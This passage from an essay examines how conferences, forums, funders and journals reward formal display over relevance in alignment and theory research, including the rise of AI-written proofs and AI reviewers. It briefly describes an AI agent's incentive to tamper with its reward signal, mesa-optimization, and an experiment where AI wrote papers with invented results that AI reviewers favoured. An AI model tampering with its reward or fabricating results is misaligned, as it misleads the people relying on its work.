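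One enthusiastic expert is weak evidence if the funder consulted many. If ten experts each had an independent 10% chance of loving a mediocre paper, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would love it. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people it asked about "Logical Induction". Critics of the grant wanted the funder to use a panel of experts and publish its reasons. Defenders replied that no established group of experts on advanced AI existed, and that a funder hoping for rare, large successes has to back some ideas that most people doubt. A panel's average score would tend to eliminate those ideas.

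The case is also hard to interpret because several things changed at once. In 2016, Open Philanthropy put off judging the fifth result until MIRI wrote it up. By the time of the second grant, MIRI had finished the paper, an eminent researcher had praised it, and the funder was less worried about appearances. Nobody can tell from a single grantee how much each change contributed, or whether other funders would have responded the same way.

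### The forecasts ten years later

Half of the advisors' 20-year period has passed. Deep learning has produced today's most capable AI systems, which developers train on large amounts of data rather than derive from a theory of ideal reasoning. The field is therefore much closer than it was in 2016 to the situation in which the advisors thought MIRI's work was least likely to help. Soares had hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, and so far it hasn't. But he had also expected that, by default, people would build powerful systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. The advisors agreed with him on that but disagreed about how dangerous it would be, which is still unsettled.

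Open Philanthropy's forecast of its own behavior was less accurate. In 2016, it thought it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The review of "Logical Induction" arguably provided that case in 2017. In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, with much the same view of the basic pros and cons as before, and in 2020 it gave $7,703,750. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its new research, so new public theorems are unlikely to explain the later grants.

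MIRI has since changed direction. In its latest fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes a communications team and a governance team, both working towards an international halt to the race to build AI that surpasses humans. MIRI bases its case on how fast the leading companies are moving, not on any failure of the theory, so the change doesn't show that its mathematics was irrelevant. It is consistent with the advisors' view that agent foundations would be least useful if deep learning advanced quickly.

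## Does forum-based alignment research resist the pressure or reproduce it?

Before deep learning dominated AI, much of the work on alignment came from MIRI or appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Authors on these forums don't have to satisfy a program committee, but they depend on votes and on their reputation among a fairly small group of colleagues and funders, and this can reward other ways of trying to impress.

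### Votes and membership

LessWrong users can cast normal or strong votes. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. The value of a strong vote depends much more on the voter's karma, according to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*.

| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

A user with 100,000 karma has only about twice the voting strength of a user with 1,000, so no single user can outvote a crowd. But vote weights reflect popularity on the site, not knowledge of the topic. A professor of learning theory who signed up today could add 1 point to a post on that subject, while someone with 10,000 karma from essays on housing policy could add 9.

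*Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a post on LessWrong, argues that weighted voting makes well-known users look as if they were always right, which would be harmful even if they almost always were. Its proposals include sorting posts by unweighted votes. One reply accepts that weighting is "a strong bet on the current culture" but considers it a good one so far, because new authors keep arriving, writing excellent posts and gaining influence. Other supporters point out that on most websites, whoever turns up when a post becomes popular decides its score.

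Weighting therefore protects the taste of established users, whether they value relevance or like clever mathematics for its own sake. Newcomers with different tastes can't easily change it.

The Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that authors need "significant trust" from existing members to join, which they may earn by posting a lot of great alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. Selective membership should weaken the reward for decorative theorems, since these should impress specialists less than outsiders. It may do less to encourage relevance, because members can admit people who share their view of which problems matter.

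### Comments in place of referees

The forums' main advantage is that researchers can publish a short idea without expanding it into a paper. In a 2018 blog post, for example, Abram Demski explained in a couple of sentences how to remove an AI agent's incentive to tamper with the signal that is supposed to tell it how well it is doing. The agent should judge its plans by its current goal, not by the signal it expects to receive. A group at DeepMind later published a 36-page paper, with simulated grid worlds and causal diagrams, whose main point one forum author considers basically the same. The extra pages added something, but Demski's sentences alone could not have passed as a conference paper.

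Challenging a prominent theory also takes less effort on a forum, where a user can just write a comment. An academic has to write a paper good enough to justify annoying the theory's supporters. A commenter under *Publish or Perish* who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong wrote that forum publication "has all the virtues of peer review without the massive downsides".

Forum posts can miss the scrutiny a referee provides, because a referee has agreed to read the paper, while commenters read whatever interests them. The Alignment Journal, a new journal described below, gives as one reason for its existence that forum posts often get no deep expert review unless they are extremely popular. Commenters also can't stop a post from appearing, so its author can ignore them. If an argument ends unresolved six replies down, the post stays up and few people read the objection.

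Referees also miss things, as they did with the flawed proof in the Adam paper, but an author who ignores a referee risks rejection.

LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users choose the older posts that have held up best. Posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. The site then features the top fifty or so for the following year. This should favor relevance more than the first round of votes does, since readers have had time to see whether they used an idea. But the judges come from the same community, and a year is too short to judge theorems that aren't used for decades. The ICLR award to the Adam paper, by comparison, came after ten years.

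### What readers vote for

The kind of rigor expected in refereed papers may even lose an author votes. One experienced alignment researcher spent about a month full-time on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36. Three posts that took a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. The one that scored 121 was a complaint about academia, whose message may have appealed to LessWrong readers. Without it, the quick posts averaged 58.5 and the slow ones 53.5, so the quick posts scored about as well with about a twentieth of the effort.

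The researcher thinks that comprehensive literature reviews lower a post's karma, while catchy titles, current controversies and opinions already popular on the site raise it. Five posts by one person are weak evidence. Another user believes that LessWrong users favor visible effort even more than academics do, since the site's highly rated posts are almost always long. But a post may also be long because its readers need different parts of it. Even if each reader needs only 70% of the post, cutting any of it could lose someone.

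Dense mathematics doesn't seem to reliably win votes on the Alignment Forum. A paper at a leading AI theory conference proved that a certain kind of highly capable agent would not try to kill everyone if its designers set one of its parameters high enough. According to the paper's author, the forum post about it had received 22 upvotes and one comment. The author took this as a failure of the forum, because people who worry about the danger should be interested in a theorem that bears so directly on it. Another user disputed parts of the account. Whether readers overlooked relevant work or declined to reward a theorem that was less relevant than its author believed, this case doesn't fit the complaint that they are too easily impressed by proofs.

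Votes on such posts are hard to interpret because few voters can follow the proofs, so the score depends mostly on how the others vote and whether they vote at all. Suppose 100 people, each with a normal vote worth 2 points, open a post with a long proof, and five of them understand it. If the others abstain, the post can't score more than 10, however useful it is. If 30 of the others upvote it because it looks impressive, it scores 50 even if all five who understand it downvote it.

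Infra-Bayesianism would be a good test. Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors got mixed reviews from Open Philanthropy's advisors, developed it with Alexander Appel and presented it in a long sequence of forum posts. The theory extends standard decision theory to agents whose hypotheses don't include the true state of the world. Researchers could compare the votes on the sequence's introduction with those on its most technical posts, then count the comments that discuss a particular step of a proof. High scores with no such comments would suggest that readers were rewarding mathematics they hadn't followed. Low scores wouldn't rule out a benefit to Kosoy's and Appel's careers, since specialists' opinions can matter more to a career than votes. Kosoy is now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

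### A prediction about forum incentives

In a LessWrong discussion of academic and industry careers, one critic predicted that as the field grew without established standards of rigor, people would compete for status by announcing new research directions, inventing terminology, using mathematics that impresses without leading to a useful claim, relying on elaborate philosophy with no experiments, and winning the approval of insiders. The critic expected the forums to repeat many of the faults described in Lipton and Steinhardt's paper, but noted that many of these researchers consider their problem the most important in the world and might refuse to publish work whose only purpose is to advance their careers.

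The part about mathematics has the least support, at least for LessWrong's general readership. It could still be true of the smaller group whose opinions affect who gets hired.

New terminology is a more likely way to show off, because a term takes almost no effort to coin and spreads its author's reputation whenever someone uses it. One forum term, "mesa-optimization", refers to training that produces a system which itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. One researcher found much of the writing on it confused, but the term was also a conceptual contribution because it named a possibility that researchers needed to discuss. One could distinguish showing off from contributing by checking whether people later used a term to make claims that could turn out to be false.

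The critic who complained about the neglected theorem also describes how claims can gain approval on the forums without anyone checking them. Someone writes an essay offering an intuition for a claim, and readers call it worth looking into. Others hear it discussed so often that they assume it must be plausible, and some start research that takes it for granted. The critic recommends that policymakers rely on peer-reviewed work, while researchers explore the rest and try to get the best ideas through review. This process makes popularity poor evidence for the forums' accepted claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

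### Reputation, jobs and grants

Alignment researchers often hire people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on an acquaintance was much easier than vetting a "random person from the internet".

In Spence's model, an employer who has discussed problems with an applicant for a year has little need for a signal of ability, so hiring through acquaintance should reduce what insiders gain by displaying their ability. Strangers may still need a hard theorem or a very popular post to get noticed. Hiring this way also favors people who live near the right offices, whether or not their work is relevant.

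Funding is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to the publication Transformer, which it also funds. A funder that judges relevance well can support work that neither voters nor referees would reward, but if it judges badly, many researchers will follow it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers for what he considers a misguided surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks function internally. His complaint mostly concerns experimental work, so the pressure he describes has little to do with formalism.

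### MIRI's decision to keep results private

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless its staff saw a specific reason to release them. Its leaders worried that a better understanding of reasoning could also help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. They wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without constantly asking whether it would be dangerous to share. They also preferred to spend time on research rather than explaining it to outsiders.

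The policy removed most of the incentive to impress referees or voters. It resembles the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when an employer can't measure the most important part of a job. Researchers who care about the problem can spend a year on a vague question without having to produce a theorem.

Researchers who keep their work private lose the outside readers who might tell them that they are working on the wrong question, and other researchers can't learn from their failures. Donors have to rely even more on their trust in the people involved. Privacy therefore removes a reason to show off technical skill, but it leaves researchers with only their own judgment to keep the work relevant.

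Secrecy at a company can create new pressures. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances rather than rigor. People who didn't expect to get clearance wondered why they should start a project.

### The ILIAD conferences

Some researchers have tried to combine refereeing with the forums' openness. ILIAD, a mathematically focused alignment conference, first met in Berkeley in 2024, with about 120 people. Its organizers then published nine papers. Their account of the experiment, ILIAD (2025), reports that there were enough submissions and the overall quality was good, but the process took more than eight months. The organizers had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside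 their expertise, and it was hard to keep a consistent standard.

Assigning reviewers at random makes relevance especially hard to judge. A reviewer from another area may be able to check some of the algebra but won't know whether the assumptions suit the problem.

For the second conference, in 2025, the organizers offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also changed the review criterion from whether a paper was novel enough to deserve publication to whether it was worth writing, meaning that at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than what already existed. A survey comparing definitions of "agent" could meet this criterion without proving anything.

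The organizers also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", which appears next to the author's own. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The Alignment Journal has published three reviewer abstracts as examples.

One review is about a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski defines what makes a decision problem fair and proves that, under certain conditions, an agent using this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warns that readers looking for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic" and says the paper is valuable because it clarifies concepts. He also notes that the theorems depend on strong assumptions.

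Another reviewer calls a result about very wide, randomly initialized neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. The third paper models how an AI system's general abilities might appear suddenly as it grows. Its reviewer finds the paper somewhat heavy on algebra relative to intuition and says its practical implications remain unclear.

All three reviewers discuss separately how surprising or heavy the mathematics is and what it is good for, much as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did in 2016. The journal chose these examples to advertise the format, so the others may be less informative. Nobody outside the process learns why a paper failed, because reviewers write abstracts only for accepted papers.

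### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. It began inviting selected authors to submit papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October, so its record is too short to show what it rewards in practice. Its advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who helped review MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy.

The Alignment Journal's three main criteria for accepting a paper are correctness, insight and value. Insight means a better principled understanding of intelligent systems, and strict novelty isn't always necessary. To have value, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, not just something that might be useful to someone at some time. This is a stronger demand for relevance than the NeurIPS criteria for theory papers, but a paper could meet it by appealing only to researchers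 who already share its author's interests. A theorem that fascinates a dozen specialists may be the most valuable thing for them to read even if it does nothing to make AI safer.

The journal's scope favors theory. A paper's main claim must still be significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The examples include theorems and formal frameworks, but also conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will normally decline, without review, an interpretability paper that reports what researchers found inside a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. An author with a useful finding of that kind would have a clear reason to attach a formal claim to it. The rule works if readers can learn from that claim how far the finding extends to other models, but otherwise it produces a theorem that adds nothing to the finding.

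Other policies discourage decorative formalism. The journal requires authors to present serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. It also welcomes refutations and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain, so researchers could get credit for instructive failures.

The journal's tentative plan for paying reviewers would also affect what gets published. A review would earn $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and double that if it was excellent. A standard review would cost the journal $900 for a forty-page paper and $300 for a ten-page one, which gives editors a reason to ask whether a long proof is worth the money. But if the author moved thirty pages of proof to an appendix, the reviewer would earn only $300 and have little financial reason to check those pages. The journal has said it may adjust its page counts in such cases.

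Rough ideas will probably stay on the forums. A reader of the announcement post, *An Alignment Journal*, asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy and conceded that such work would be especially hard to review. The journal's scope now includes moral philosophy, but editors will reject essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

### The pressures in each setting

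Suppose a researcher has a useful idea that takes two paragraphs to explain. To get it into a conference, they would feel pressure to make it look new and laborious. On LessWrong, they would do better by giving it a catchy title and relating it to a current controversy. To interest the specialists on the Alignment Forum, they might name the idea and connect it to a problem that respected members already care about. For the Alignment Journal, they would look for a general claim behind it, and might be tempted to prove a theorem.

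Forums weaken the pressure on researchers to add formalism just to impress, but strengthen the pressure to be readable, topical and well connected. None of these guarantees relevance, though people can more easily notice when an idea doesn't address its problem if the post is readable.

Agent foundations researchers have posted very formal work on forums, where no program committee asked for it and dense posts may earn few votes. Training, taste, and a sincere belief that the problem needs mathematics explain this better than pressure from referees does. But those researchers still needed salaries, and the people who hired and funded them may have shared their taste.

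## What happens to the reward for difficulty when AI can write the proofs?

In the example adapted from Spence, a decorative theorem signaled ability because it took an able author 4 units of effort and a weaker author 12. Suppose an AI system can now write the theorem, and prompting it takes every author 1 unit. If reviewers still accept only papers with theorems, every author will include one, and reviewers will no longer be able to use theorems to tell able authors from weaker ones.

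The table compares the two situations with a lottery. As before, acceptance is worth 10, half the authors are able, there is room for half the papers, and 60% of able authors' papers and 20% of weaker authors' papers are relevant.

| | Theorem costs 4 and 12 | Theorem costs 1 and 1 | Lottery, no theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able author's expected gain | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Weaker author's expected gain | 0 | 4 | 5 |
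| Relevant share of the program | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The program becomes less relevant even though nobody has written a worse paper. Asking for harder theorems doesn't help, because when a theorem of any given difficulty takes both groups the same effort, either both find it worthwhile or neither does. If AI had only reduced the effort from 4 and 12 to 1 and 3, reviewers could restore the original levels by demanding theorems four times as hard.

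### Relevance or a new display

Reviewers who notice the problem could judge relevance directly. Suppose they accept the papers they consider relevant and fill any remaining places at random. If they judge 70% of papers correctly, 58% of the program will be relevant. To match the 60% they used to get by relying on theorems, they need to be right about 73% of the time, which may be hard. NeurIPS co-authors agreed 68% of the time on which of two joint papers contributed more. If their errors were independent, each was right about 80% of the time, but they knew the papers far better than a reviewer would.

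Reviewers could instead look for another display of ability that is harder for weaker authors, such as an oral examination. If it takes an effort of 4 for able authors and 12 for weaker ones, the results are the same as before. Reviewers can again tell who is able, and the conference program is as relevant as it was when they judged ability by theorems.

Before either change happens, AI can worsen the neglect of relevance by making proofs easier to write. In the earlier example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, reviewers valued relevance three times as much as difficulty. Suppose AI lets an author produce ten times as much difficulty with the same effort. A unit of effort then earns 10 if spent on difficulty and at most 3 if spent on relevance. Authors would neglect relevance even if reviewers always recognized it, and would keep doing so until reviewers gave difficulty less credit.

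Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes a similar trap. Mathematicians get credit for solving an important problem only if they are first, so they have an incentive to use AI to solve as many as possible and spend little time on the writing. Once some people do this, others have to follow or lose out on jobs. Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, solved an open problem in queueing theory with AI and then spent three weeks with an advisor making the proof clear, while worrying that someone else would publish first.

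### How far the cost has fallen

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to hundreds of open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. A version of the proof passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result while rumors of the AI proof circulated (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

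In November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. When two companies can prove the same conjecture on the same day, being first is weak evidence of anyone's ability.

Companies may have spent heavily on these proofs, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary author pays. Other reports are closer to the example:

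- Harlev got a proof of a fairly well-known conjecture about queues from GPT-5.6 in a single attempt.
- Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the price of solving some long-open problems at a few thousand dollars of computing.
- Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

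As recently as March, Abdelmoneum and colleagues estimated that turning a strong idea into a solid paper on machine learning theory often took about a thousand prompts, if it was possible at all. A decorative theorem is usually much easier to prove than any of these results, so an AI system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture should also be able to prove that an operator in a paper about X-ray software is continuous.

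AI may not have made proofs equally easy for everyone to produce. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, observes that people increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions from AI. But Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, describes an AI proof in graph theory that relied on a two-page prompt, which Boldt has no doubt experts wrote. The prompt had several AI agents try different approaches and check one another's work. Tao also notes that most frontier problems remain unsolved even with enormous computing budgets. A proof of one would still be impressive, though the list of such problems is changing quickly.

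The remaining cost may also depend on a lab's funding. If a theorem costs a well-funded lab 4 and a poorly funded one 12, proving it still distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but reviewers who think they are selecting for ability are selecting for funding. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post carried by the blog aggregator Planet Musings (2026), complains that producing the best science depends less and less on talent and more on wealth and connections.

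### What mathematicians propose to reward

Many mathematicians now say openly that proofs stood in for other goals. Tao says problem solving was a largely accurate proxy for longer-term goals while proofs were scarce, but has since become misaligned with them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians, says theorem production has been the main measure of achievement in hiring and promotion for decades. It recommends giving less credit for proving a result first, especially if AI could have supplied the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments give more credit for good questions, new research directions and clear exposition, and suggests they could ask job applicants for explanatory videos.

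Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants "motivated explanations" to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example of what the old system missed. The theorem he ranks as his second best takes only a few pages of ordinary group theory once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier, so a committee that rewarded difficulty would have seen little value in it.

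Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Someone who could explain it clearly would be offering a scarce skill. But an anonymous tenure-track mathematician, in an essay carried by Planet Musings, argues that AI already explains proofs very well when asked to go step by step, so committees can't judge people by their written explanations either. The mathematician could have released ten papers in one semester from problems solved with AI, and wants to know what will count for tenure.

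If the anonymous author is right, explanations will stop signaling ability, just as theorems did. They would still be useful, because a reader learns as much from a clear explanation whoever wrote it. A decorative theorem is useless once it stops impressing reviewers. A clear explanation can also show that a result is irrelevant. Doctors reading a clear account of the forty-page proof about X-ray software would learn on the first page that the proof assumes both hospitals use the same scanners.

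For hiring, the proposals would mostly change how candidates show their ability. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments and graduate programs to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations instead of treating papers as decisive. The anonymous author would abolish journals and give credit at live workshops, where participants present parts of a proof to one another. These formats would show who understands the mathematics, which makes them reasonable for a department hiring for ability, but a candidate could still give a brilliant talk about a theorem that helps nobody.

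The same change would affect funders of alignment research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside experts how long other people would need to get results like MIRI's. If AI could produce all such results in an afternoon, the answers would no longer distinguish one group from another, and Open Philanthropy would have to rely more on its advisors' views of relevance. On the alignment forums, AI probably does more to make long posts less impressive than it does for proofs, since length is no longer good evidence of effort.

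### Quotas and norms

So far, some institutions have responded by limiting how much people can submit. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the website where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation.

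| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. Papers from September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make research faster and easier, which could mean more good papers as well as more bad ones.

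The cap makes authors with many results choose among them, but they can choose whichever earn the most credit. It is also high enough that the anonymous mathematician with ten papers could post eight of them in a four-month semester. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so large groups can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of publication should depend on how much science people are doing, not on how much time arXiv's volunteer moderators have. Harlev reports that ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* have also introduced quotas, and that the journal now puts more weight on clear writing. A writing standard at least affects which papers get in, though a clear paper can still be irrelevant.

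Other proposals concern what authors should supply along with a proof. The Leiden Declaration, which many mathematicians endorsed in June 2026, asks authors to disclose their use of AI, track down earlier work that the AI failed to cite, and provide a machine-checkable version where feasible. In August, Boldt went further, proposing that authors who publish AI-generated results always provide a machine-checkable version and publish their prompts and the exact software they used. Boldt would also have them write an explanation themselves, covering the significance of the result and its connections to other problems.

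Boldt expects the complaint that other mathematicians don't face these demands, and replies that authors who use AI have done much less work and should carry a heavier burden. Part of the aim is to protect referees from a flood of quick, poor papers. Boldt wants publishing to take more work again, restoring what Spence would call a signaling cost.

Of the three demands, only explaining why a result matters bears directly on relevance. Publishing a prompt takes almost no effort, and AI can increasingly write machine-checkable proofs, so neither of those demands will deter weak papers for long. An author who can't say what the theorem does for the problem in the introduction would have to leave the explanation out or bluff, and a referee could ask about it. This works only if the author, rather than an AI, writes the explanation, and referees may be unable to verify that.

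### What a proof checker leaves open

Boldt's demand for machine checking addresses a real weakness of peer review, which let through the flawed proofs about Adam and AMSGrad. A Lean user writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps.

A proof written by AI can be far too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need about 200 days.

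Boldt mentions two ways a checked proof can still go wrong. The formal definitions may not match what the author meant, and AI systems have found bugs that cause proof checkers to accept false proofs. Even so, a checked proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar argument in ordinary prose.

The checker can't establish relevance because it examines only the step from assumptions to conclusion. The forty-page theorem has the form "if the hospitals differ only in how common each disease is, then this many new scans are enough". Lean can confirm this statement even though the first half is false for the doctors' hospital. Someone could add scanners to the formal definitions, but a person would still have to visit the hospital to see whether the definitions fit.

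One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal and image processing. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes about n·log n steps, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n·(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a list of a billion numbers, the change in the exponent alone saves about one part in three trillion. The theorem is highly relevant to a paper about the limits of computation and useless to one that promises faster medical scans, but a proof checker would treat both papers the same way.

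AI companies have their own reasons to prefer impressive problems. Tao explains that they gave priority to mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that one concern behind the Leiden Declaration is that companies will choose questions that show off their models but have little impact on mathematics. Solving a famous open problem can signal to customers that a model is capable, much as proving a hard theorem signals to reviewers that an author is.

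Abdelmoneum and colleagues ran into the same limit with their paper-writing software. The software can often check whether a step is correct, but they know of no automatic score that reliably measures what a piece of research is worth. Training that relies on checkable answers will therefore tend to make correct proofs easy to produce before it makes relevant ones easy to find.

Machine checking could still help indirectly, because a reviewer who doesn't have to verify forty pages of algebra has more time to ask whether the assumptions suit the problem. Whether reviewers would use the time that way depends on what the conference asks of them and whether they write the review themselves.

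### AI reviewers

Many reviewers already have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimates that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written (cited in Lee, 2026, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*).

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) modeled what could happen when AI both writes and reviews papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had AI models write papers from the same keywords. Another AI system then simulated the review process, with three reviewers, an author's reply and an area chair. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

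| | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the paper on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

Running the experiments in the AI-written papers would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had the AI predict the results and write them up. The AI reviewers therefore preferred papers whose experiments had never been run. A trial at the second hospital is a good signal of relevance only if an author whose software fails can't report a success, and a reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell a real trial from an invented one.

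Li and colleagues showed human judges the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers most favored the AI-written paper. The judges chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. With so few pairs, their preference for the human-written papers could be chance, but they clearly didn't see the large advantage that the AI reviewers saw.

Style seems to explain much of the gap. When Li and colleagues had an AI model rephrase 40% of the text in a set of human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the difference between human and AI papers. The AI-written papers were shorter, with longer words and a more varied vocabulary, though short texts repeat fewer words anyway. Human-written papers whose abstracts used more negative words, often to discuss risks, bias or limitations, scored lower. An author might therefore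 lose points for warning that a theorem doesn't cover different scanners.

The simulation has limits. Its AI reviewers matched real ICLR decisions in 73.7% of cases, but Li and colleagues had left out papers with middling scores, which are the hardest to call. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. The study found a bias toward polished presentation, but it didn't count equations or theorems, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers favor formalism. They might even be better than tired humans at noticing when a paper never uses its theorem.

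Researchers could find out quickly by giving AI reviewers all three versions of the 95 papers from the experiment proposed earlier. Li and colleagues' system read about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per paper, so reviewing all 285 versions would take about 57 million tokens, and researchers wouldn't need to recruit volunteers. Authors can run the same test on their own drafts before a deadline and submit the version that scores best.

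## Can a research community change what its venues reward?

Theoretical computer scientists have tried to change what their conferences reward. Their field studies what computers can and can't do, mostly by proving theorems. Its two most influential conferences are the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS). In March 2008, ten prominent researchers published a protest against how the field's program committees chose papers.

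### The 2008 statement

In *On evaluating conceptual contributions*, Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues (2008) objected to what they saw as a growing tendency among committees to give most of the weight to technical considerations and little to conceptual ones, and to treat technical simplicity as a drawback.

They used "conceptual" to mean anything in a paper that its author can explain briefly, with little notation, and that still changes how readers see the subject. Examples include a new problem, a new way of modeling an old one, and a new connection between two problems. They wrote that most papers mix conceptual and technical contributions.

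They also explained how well-meaning reviewers could miss a good idea. Once experts understand a new concept, it becomes part of how they think, and they forget that it wasn't obvious before. If this is right, an author who explains an idea well may lose credit for it. The statement recommends asking anyone who calls an idea obvious whether it was obvious to them before they read the paper.

A conceptual contribution can still be irrelevant. For example, an elegant new model of how hospitals differ could leave out their scanners. Michael Mitzenmacher supported the statement but said it didn't go far enough. He wanted committees to reward evidence that a result was useful outside theory, such as a simulation, a prototype or published code.

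### Objections from colleagues

Aaronson posted the statement on a blog as *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, where it drew 102 comments. Many were from supporters, some of whom described similar experiences. Daniel Golovin wrote that some of his papers narrowly missed acceptance, then got worse reviews after he improved the results, simplified the proofs, and resubmitted them to conferences that were no more prestigious. This is better evidence than most anecdotes because it compares a paper with a simpler version of itself. But different people probably reviewed the two versions, and reviewers often disagree.

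Jonathan Katz asked whether anyone had evidence of a problem. Salil Vadhan, one of the ten signatories, conceded that they had no statistics, only impressions from attending conferences, serving on committees and writing papers. He wasn't sure what convincing evidence would look like.

The most discussed example was the 1980s paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Oded Goldreich, another signatory, recalled that committees had rejected it three times for no good reason, and that the first version already contained the basic concepts. Paul Beame, who saw the drafts as a student, remembered the rejected versions as missing an important part of the theory. Henry Cohn guessed that the referees had noticed the new concepts but hadn't expected them to lead anywhere. A commenter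 using the name Kirk replied that committees had also rejected far more ideas that really were bad.

Those rejections happened more than twenty years before the statement, so they aren't evidence that the problem was getting worse. Goldreich answered that committees in the 1980s made mistakes about new concepts but at least tried to avoid them.

Kirk also questioned whether committees were competent to judge concepts. If a paper claims to overturn something economists believe, a committee of computer scientists can check the theorem but can't easily tell whether economists will care. Kirk feared that conference papers would start to resemble grant proposals, with the boldest claims winning.

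Gil Kalai thought that committees should judge papers one at a time, without a general policy, and pointed out that the signatories already had plenty of influence. He also defended difficulty, calling the ability to overcome it a worthwhile goal and "a badge of honor". His example was smoothed analysis, a way of explaining why some algorithms run faster in practice than their worst cases suggest. He wrote that defining it was a nice achievement, but that what made Spielman and Teng's paper great was the hard theorem that came with the definition.

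Mikkel Thorup worried about depth, reasoning that if a new problem deserves d papers in all, only about one paper in d should introduce a new problem. At a conference with 80 places, where each problem deserves five papers, 16 places would go to papers that introduce new problems. A committee that accepted 40 such papers would start more lines of research than the conference had room to continue.

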